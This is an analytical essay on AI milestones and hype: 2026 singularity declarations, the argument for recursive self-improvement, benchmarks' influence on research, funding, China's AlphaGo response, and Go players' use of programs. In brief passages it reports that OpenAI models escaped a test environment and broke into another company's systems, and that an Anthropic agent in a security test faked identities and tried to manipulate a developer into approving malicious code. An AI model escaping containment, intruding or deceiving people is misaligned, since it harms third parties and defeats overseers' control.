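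Brockman thinks it matters little whether a system stores memories in its network or in a file, as long as it adapts to the person it works for. That seems right in principle, since people also rely on notes. But memory files only help if the system can find the right note months later and change its behaviour because of it. Hendrycks and colleagues give a way to test this, and a high score on their test would support the argument in *Nature* more than another gold medal would.

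### The idea of a singularity

A declaration of AGI is about a machine's present abilities. To announce a technological singularity is to say something about what happens next.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for example because its value becomes infinite. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in a 1958 tribute to his friend John von Neumann. Without mentioning intelligent machines, he recalled a conversation about how accelerating technological progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

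In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

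The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge combined the two ideas in a 1993 essay. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and thought the human era would end soon afterwards. He thought such intelligence could arise in several ways, including through people enhancing their own minds with computers. He wrote that the triggering event would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", as quoted in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*.

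Ray Kurzweil gave the singularity a date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He extrapolated from the exponential growth of computing to predict human-level AI around 2029, and he expected humans and computers to merge around 2045. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) credits the book with helping to popularize the term "singularity".

These writers described different events. Progress could become unpredictable without an intelligence explosion, and machines could design better machines even if humans never merged with them. Anyone who announces the singularity therefore has to say which event has happened.

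### The declarations of 2026

In May 2026 Demis Hassabis told a company conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". On a podcast released in late July, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Musk, who had been saying the same since January, repeated it that month. They spoke shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* adds that Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the phrase "the AI exponential".

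Hassabis's phrase is the weakest claim, since someone in the foothills has not reached the mountain. Altman's version is the hardest to test. His June 2025 blog post "The Gentle Singularity" describes a gradual transformation in which each new ability soon becomes routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that people could then treat any new ability as a sign that the transformation has arrived. Almost anything short of a halt in AI progress, including a steady stream of better products, would confirm this kind of singularity.

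Marcus complained that none of these executives had defined what they meant. He thought the claim was plainly false by the usual standards, because people can still switch the systems off. Huang, who would announce AGI a few weeks later, dismissed talk of a singularity as "made up". Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, said that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, which had not happened.

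The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that the sense of standing at a critical moment, which many people in the industry describe, is no evidence of one, because from any point on an exponential curve the path ahead looks impossibly steep and the path behind looks flat. Bostrom suggests that a singularity could also begin unnoticed, just as somebody who falls into a large black hole can cross the point of no return without noticing anything. If both are right, we can't judge from excitement or calm whether a singularity has begun, and the case has to rest on the mechanism that Good described.

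### From surpassed tasks to a runaway

Written out, the argument from machines that beat people at particular tasks to a technological singularity runs:

1. AI research is among the tasks at which machines surpass people, or soon will be.
2. Machines that are better at AI research produce better machines, which then do the same.
3. New improvements don't become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them.
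4. No step that depends on people limits the pace.
5. Therefore progress accelerates until people can no longer predict or control it.

A small calculation shows why the third premise is so important. Suppose that each generation of AI makes research s times as fast, but that the next improvement takes d times as much work as the last. Each generation then takes d/s times as long to develop as the one before. If the first takes 12 months and every generation doubles the speed of research (s = 2), the outcome depends on d:

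| Work needed for the next improvement | Months for successive generations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.75, 5.1 ... | Any number of generations arrive within 48 months |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 ... | One generation a year |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 ... | Progress slows down |

Only the first row describes a singularity in the mathematical sense. AI does the research and improves itself in all three rows, so evidence that AI helps to build AI can't show which row matches our situation.

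Most of the figures on whether AI systems surpass AI researchers come from the companies that build the systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic added that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. But humans supervised the work Claude led, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the 26% figure doesn't show whether Claude did the work better than a person would.

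The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he sees no clear improvement in the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks. The two findings could both be true, because they concern different companies and a company can give a model more of its work before the model gets better at the hardest parts.

Gains in AI clearly feed back into improving AI to some extent. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, accepts that AI is slowly taking over the improvement of AI, but he doubts that anything new has begun. He says that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint, and in computing as old as the compiler. His examples show that feedback alone is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion, because compilers helped people write better compilers for decades without one.

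In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter object that today's models can't improve themselves, because a model's internal settings are fixed once training ends. Making a smarter model takes another training run, with new data that people have selected, tens of thousands of chips and a lot of energy. They concede that models help by generating training data and writing code, but always within a process that people started.

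This is accurate, but Good's argument requires only a machine that can design a better successor, not one that rewrites itself while it runs. A model with fixed settings could do that. It also matters little if a person starts the process, as long as the person does nothing more. Riemer and Peter also deny that human and machine intelligence can be ranked on a single scale, and Seth says that a singularity would have to be "good at everything". Either point counts against saying that machines have surpassed people in general, but the feedback loop only requires them to surpass people at AI research.

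**Whether improvements become too hard to find.** The launch of Astra provides evidence on both sides, depending on the test. Brockman said it was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 specialized chips. On Artificial Analysis's general index, it scored no higher than its predecessor and cost about 75% more per task, and the firm's researchers questioned whether AI companies were using large amounts of computing for small gains. But on ARC-AGI-3, it scored about eight times as high as its predecessor when both were tested with the same harness.

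*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that progress is unlikely to stop at the level of the most capable humans. Programs have surpassed that level in Go and in predicting the shapes of proteins, more computing has reliably produced better systems, and developers can still add more. The paper acknowledges that many of the superhuman programs work quite differently from people. Its argument is good evidence that human ability is not an upper limit, but weak evidence about acceleration, because a developer who needs ever more computing for each advance could be in any row of the table.

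People currently limit the pace of AI development. Axios reports that humans still select research goals, validate results and oversee the computing that training requires. If AI did 26% of a project's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would finish about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work. These figures assume that each share of the work takes the same share of the time, which Anthropic's measurements don't establish.

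Some steps in developing AI would take time even without people. If each new generation needs three months of training and testing that AI can't shorten, at most four can arrive in a year. Developers could save some of that time by testing less or by letting one model approve the next, so the maximum pace depends partly on how much checking they are willing to give up.

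## What the announcements do

Sixteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the Chinese government published a national plan for AI. Professional Go players began to train with programs modelled on AlphaGo, and in 2019 Lee retired. People often credit the match with all of these developments, but the timing shows only that they came after it. We need evidence from the people who made a decision to show that the match contributed to it, and a comparison with people the match did not reach to show that it caused a change.

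| Supposed effect | Best evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers change what they work on | Histories, interviews and counts of papers | Contests and benchmarks contributed |
| Claimants gain money and standing | Dates, and admissions by some researchers | Money sometimes followed |
| Governments change policy | Two advisers' account of China's AI plan | The AlphaGo match probably contributed |
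| Go players get better | A comparison of players with and without Go programs | Access to the programs probably caused it |

### Chess and the search tree

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended using expensive computer time for chess by calling chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their early work. Ensmenger (2011) extends the comparison in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*. Working with fruit flies led geneticists to study how traits are inherited and to neglect how embryos develop. Ensmenger argues that chess had a similar effect on AI because it favoured a technique called minimax search.

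In 1950, Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He described two approaches. A Type-A program looks a limited number of moves ahead and examines nearly every line of play within that limit, while a Type-B program follows only the promising lines, as a strong human player does. Shannon preferred Type B but described only Type A in detail.

A minimax program scores each position at the end of its search, then works backwards, assuming that White will always choose the highest score available and Black the lowest. Suppose White has two possible moves. Black's replies to the first lead to positions worth +3 and −1, and the replies to the second lead to +1 and 0. White should play the second move, because Black would answer the first with the reply worth −1. Alpha–beta pruning shortens the search. Once the program has found that the second move guarantees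 0, it can drop the first as soon as it finds the −1, however many replies remain.

A faster computer could search further ahead, so these programs improved every few years without any new idea about intelligence. Chess already had ratings and tournaments that showed the improvement. After a minimax program called Chess 4.0 won computer championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned Type-B programs. They also gave up the aim Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had argued for in 1958, that a chess program should find good moves for the right reasons, by simulating human thought. When Deep Blue won in 1997, the AI pioneer John McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the century breeding fruit flies for racing.

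Ensmenger makes a convincing case about computer chess, where a rival method vanished after losing tournaments. The case is weaker for AI as a whole, because chess cannot have set the agenda for all the different kinds of work in the field. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes the same decades as a time when AI researchers could hardly agree on anything. One group worked on formal logic, another on simulating how people solve problems, and a third on intelligence as the product of many simple modules. The main commercial success was the expert system, which drew conclusions from facts and rules entered by hand.

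Search was also more useful than McCarthy implied in his joke. Hsu notes that algorithms developed through work on games are still used, and AlphaGo relied partly on search.

Most of the influence on research that Ensmenger describes came through regular tournaments, decades before Deep Blue's victory. Afterward, researchers lost interest in chess, and some turned to Go.

### What shared tests did to AI research

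Koch and Peterson give a similar account of benchmarks, with more evidence. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and analysed 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018.

The history of these announcements begins with DARPA, the American military research agency, which had funded AI generously for decades without a good way to judge the results. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager there, proposed a speech recognition competition. Teams would run their programs on recordings the programs had not encountered before, and the most accurate would win the grant. Every team had to share its methods.

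In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program from BBN Technologies narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won decisively. Counting correctly transcribed words was a crude measure, but it settled a dispute that had lasted for years.

This is the best case for shared tests, and Koch and Peterson accept it. They argue that AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers gave up some of their freedom to choose their own problems, but they object to what happened later.

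In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by more than ten percentage points. Its error rate was about 15%, three times that of the trained annotator whom later programs had to beat, although Hsu writes that it was more reliable than a human at this task. AlexNet closely resembled a network from 1989, but graphics chips had allowed its makers to increase the number of adjustable settings from about 10,000 to 60 million. From 2013 the number of papers on deep learning rose sharply. The number on rival methods stayed roughly level while the field grew, so their share shrank.

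Koch and Peterson think that benchmarks encouraged this. Once reviewers expected a record score, the safest way to get a paper published was to slightly modify the current record holder. Researchers also used to plot a program's accuracy against the number of examples it had learned from, which drew attention to methods that needed little data. Tables that listed only accuracy largely replaced those plots. A method that was easier to understand or cheaper to run, but slightly less accurate, then had little chance of being noticed.

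The publication counts cannot show how much of the narrowing was due to benchmarks, since they would look much the same if researchers had switched to deep learning simply because it worked better. Koch and Peterson's own history also shows that benchmarks can coexist with a variety of methods. In the 1990s and 2000s researchers already competed for accuracy, yet several families of methods became popular in turn. Around 2012 the supply of data and computing grew, and deep learning could use it far better than its rivals could. Large companies then had the money to keep developing deep learning. In 2022 the American government spent a little over $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion.

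A stronger test would compare branches of AI that adopted benchmarks at different times and check whether variety fell after each adoption. Until somebody does this, we can fairly say that benchmarks contributed to the narrowing, but not that they would have caused it on their own.

### Money and standing

The 1997 chess match paid $700,000 to the winner and $400,000 to the loser. IBM put up the prize money and, according to Ensmenger, had spent millions of dollars on Deep Blue, so it cannot have profited from the prize. Its wish for publicity is evidence of a motive, but we can't infer from it how much IBM gained.

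A 2003 documentary, *Game Over: Kasparov and the Machine*, suggested that IBM had used the victory to push up its share price. A higher price after the match would not be enough to show even that the victory had raised it, because American shares in general rose sharply in 1997. Economists deal with this problem by calculating an abnormal return:

AR = R − (α + βR_m)

Here R is the return on the company's shares that day and R_m is the return on the whole market. The constants α and β, estimated from earlier trading, describe how the shares usually move with the market. Suppose α is 0, β is 1, and IBM's shares rose 3% on a day when the market rose 2%. The abnormal return is one percentage point, which the victory might explain if IBM had no other news that day. Even then, the figure would measure only how investors reacted, not what IBM had intended or whether it sold more computers.

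Publicity from a win does not always lead to sales. After Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM hoped to turn it into a tool for medical diagnosis but did not find a viable market for it. Hsu reports that Watson struggled to learn from new medical papers, handle inconsistent patient records and compare new patients with earlier ones.

A win can also improve a field's standing. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked chess programs, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers later arranged for him to play MIT's program MacHack, and he lost badly. They used the result for years to deflect criticism, although Dreyfus had never claimed to be a good player and his main arguments did not depend on whether he could win. Ensmenger also notes that chess tournaments gave researchers visible progress to show in the 1970s, after a critical British report led to cuts in AI funding.

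In 2026 some of the largest claims coincided with large investments. In August, alongside the executives' statements about a singularity, Axios reported that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build AI that improves itself. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with several colleagues to found another start-up, Discovery Loop, with money and computing power from Google. At the beginning of September, the president of OpenAI and the head of Nvidia spoke of AGI as having arrived. On 29 September Reuters relayed a Bloomberg News report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026).

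The timing is weak evidence that the executives were trying to raise their companies' valuations. AI companies now raise money so often that their announcements will regularly fall close to a funding round. If a company spends six months of the year in talks with investors, about half of its announcements will come during those talks even if it picks the dates at random. OpenAI had also just released a new model, which is a good enough reason to talk about what the model could do.

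To show intent, researchers would need a message or draft in which the company chose a date or wording with investors in mind, or evidence that it rescheduled an announcement to suit a share sale. Without such records, they could check whether companies make stronger claims in the weeks before a funding round than in other weeks, after accounting for new model releases.

Because of Anthropic's coming stock market debut, Levent Alpöge asked permission before he announced the Riemann proof. This is the closest to a documented case of timing an announcement to raise the share price, but it shows only that he was thinking about the share sale.

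Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 25 AI specialists in the United Kingdom. Many said they often had to exaggerate their promises slightly to convince investors and secure funds, although they also worried that hype could harm their research. People have little reason to invent such an admission, so it is good evidence of how these specialists seek funding. It is much weaker evidence of what the head of a large company has in mind when mentioning AGI.

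### China's "Sputnik moment"

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, and the United States reacted by founding the agency that became DARPA. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, popularized the idea that AlphaGo gave China a similar shock. In a book extract published by TVO, he describes how AlphaGo defeated the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017 and notes that the government issued its national AI plan less than two months later. The Asia Society's introduction to the same passage goes further, calling the match "the incident that catalyzed Beijing's feverish rush" to catch up with the Americans. Hsu states the causal claim as fact, writing that AlphaGo's victories spurred China to invest billions.

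The dates below come from Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, and The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | China starts "Internet Plus", a policy it later links to AI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| By July 2016 | Central authorities approve the drafting of a new AI plan |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 scientific "megaprojects", none of them devoted to AI |
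| Mid to late 2016 | The Obama administration releases its AI plans |
| February 2017 | China adds AI as a 16th megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| June 2017 | The city of Tianjin announces a $5 billion AI fund |
| July 2017 | The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the national plan |

Ke Jie's defeat cannot have prompted the plan, because the authorities had approved drafting it at least ten months earlier. The defeat might have affected the plan's final wording or when it was released, but the dates alone can't show that.

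The match against Lee Sedol is a more plausible cause. Ding cites two professors who had advised on the plan and called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their AI strategy. This is the best evidence for the claim, because the professors were close enough to know. But it is a recollection, and having helped to produce the plan, they may have had a reason to favor a dramatic origin that made it sound more important.

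Other evidence suggests that China was already moving in this direction. The Diplomat reports that the new plan built on earlier research led by Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) says that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets. The list of megaprojects is also hard to reconcile with a sudden panic. The government named 15 scientific priorities four months after Lee Sedol's defeat but did not list AI separately until seven months later, though slow procedures might explain part of the delay.

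Several specialists on China explain the plan without attributing it to a shock. Rogier Creemers, in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues), describes it as a legacy of central planning. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* mentions the reading that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by the people who wrote it. The China Project's *China's AI trajectory is set by entrepreneurs and international collaboration* argues that businesses led and the government followed. AlphaGo could still have played a part, because officials who already wanted an AI plan could have used the match to win over their colleagues.

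The Diplomat adds that the Chinese leadership saw AlphaGo, alongside the American government's AI plans, as a sign that the United States was pulling ahead. Because both came in the same year, nobody can say how much the match contributed. It probably gave an existing effort more urgency, a smaller role than Sputnik's.

Lee's original version of the Sputnik comparison was more careful than many later ones: in a passage that de Seta quotes, he wrote that the excitement in China "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik". De Seta also reports that the authorities banned Chinese websites from covering the match against Ke Jie live, even in text, probably because they feared for national pride. The ban suggests that they took the match seriously, but it also limited how much the match could alarm the public.

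Investors and officials can use the comparison to a "Sputnik moment" to attract money or justify a budget. In *This is China's Sputnik moment*, Meng (2023) draws on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang to argue that international capital and the Chinese state have come to talk about AI in similar ways. American officials had already used foreign programmes to justify spending. In the 1980s, according to Koch and Peterson, a Japanese project to build computers for AI helped persuade DARPA to invest $1 billion.

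### The slowdown debate of 2026

In 2026 people used the same milestones to argue for opposite policies. The most disputed was the growing role of AI systems in building their successors. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He concluded that AI companies should let outside evaluators work inside them and should coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments should cooperate too. Investors in Recursive Superintelligence had put money into speeding up the same trend. Ramez Naam saw little improvement on real research tasks and questioned whether an intelligence explosion was happening.

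Amodei and the investors both expect AI to do much of the work of improving AI soon. Their conclusions differ because they make different assumptions about whether people can keep such systems under control and whether the benefits are worth the risk. Naam questions the expectation they share. A new record can support or weaken that expectation, but it can't settle the disagreement about control.

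Some people hold both positions. Sam Altman, who had welcomed the singularity in July, backed Amodei's call in September, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He cited the delay as proof that a company could deal with the danger by itself, though a supporter of a slowdown could also cite it as proof that the models had become dangerous.

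Test results can be used in the same way. In August the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that an Anthropic agent had created fake identities during a cybersecurity test and tried to manipulate a real software developer into approving malicious code. Safety advocates can cite the deception, promoters can cite the skill it required, and sceptics can cite Axios's observation that the test was unusually permissive.

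Critics of hype sometimes treat a company's warnings as advertising, since a product that might threaten humanity must be powerful. The suspicion is reasonable, because even a sincere warning can impress investors, but a warning that impresses investors can still be true. Anyone judging whether Amodei is right has to look at the evidence of what the systems can do, even if they suspect his motives.

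### What the public read and what the players did

Curran, Sun and Hong (2020), in *Anthropomorphizing AlphaGo*, compared Chinese and American news coverage of AlphaGo by counting how often certain themes appeared and reading the articles more closely. The Chinese press was more likely to present the program as non-threatening. Curran and colleagues attribute this to cultural differences and the two countries' different understandings of Go.

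This result seems at odds with the story of a national shock, but both can be true, since a journalist can describe a program as harmless to humanity while an official worries that Americans built it. Government control of the press, rather than culture, could also explain the result. The Chinese government supervises the press, and its 2017 ban on live coverage shows that it was willing to control what people learned about AlphaGo. A comparison with newspapers in South Korea or Japan, where Go is also an old and respected game but the press is freer, would help to separate the two explanations.

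Go players reacted differently from either press. *The technological drama of AI* (Minocher, 2024) examined 837 posts about AlphaGo, written between 2016 and 2020 on the online Go forum r/baduk, along with newsletters of the American Go Association and DeepMind's publications. Most of the forum's members write in English and many live in North America, so they don't represent the much larger Go communities of East Asia.

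When DeepMind announced in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, an editorial in *Nature* compared such machines to an oracle and said they would "demand faith". Go players thought that Fan Hui was not the opponent who mattered, and many doubted the program would beat Lee Sedol. One asked what AlphaGo could do for the game. Others hoped it would help amateurs analyse their own games and create practice problems for them.

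DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but it published a description of a later version, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned entirely by playing 29 million games against itself. In October 2017 the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto calculated how long an ordinary computer would take to reproduce it. At about 9.3 seconds per move and roughly 200 moves per game, one machine would need about 1,700 years to play that many games.

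Pascutto therefore asked other people to lend their computers. The result was Leela Zero, a free program whose code anyone could inspect and change. The program had played more than 21 million games against itself by the time the project ended in February 2021. Amateurs and professionals used it to study their games. Michael Redmond, who had commentated on move 37, used it to analyse AlphaGo's games. Minocher concludes that the players were always more than an audience, since they rejected the idea of an oracle and built their own tool.

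Minocher also describes a 2021 study of 1.3 million moves by professional players, which comes closer to proving cause and effect than anything else in this debate. South Korean men have to do military service, and players who were serving had no access to Go programs, so the researchers could compare them with those who had it. After open programs such as Leela Zero became available, the players with access made better decisions, while those without it did not improve. Soldiers presumably also have less time to practise, but that was already true before these programs existed, so that alone can't explain why only the others improved at that point.

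Go players improved after they could see how a program evaluated different moves, rather than when AlphaGo's moves first became public.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) is a larger study by some of the same researchers and covers a longer period. It compares more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a Go program preferred. Players' decisions became significantly better after programs surpassed people. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and those moves tended to be better than new moves in earlier years. Because a program graded the moves, players who copied programs would automatically score higher, but this is less of a problem because the programs really are stronger than people. The study is weaker evidence about the cause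 because it has no comparison group without access to the programs.

When the Go player Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, at 36, he told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player there would be "an entity that cannot be defeated", meaning AI programs. His account is the best evidence of why he stopped, though he had also fallen out with South Korea's professional players' association and left it in 2016. Other professionals may have felt differently. Ke Jie, who had lost all three of his games against AlphaGo, went on competing.
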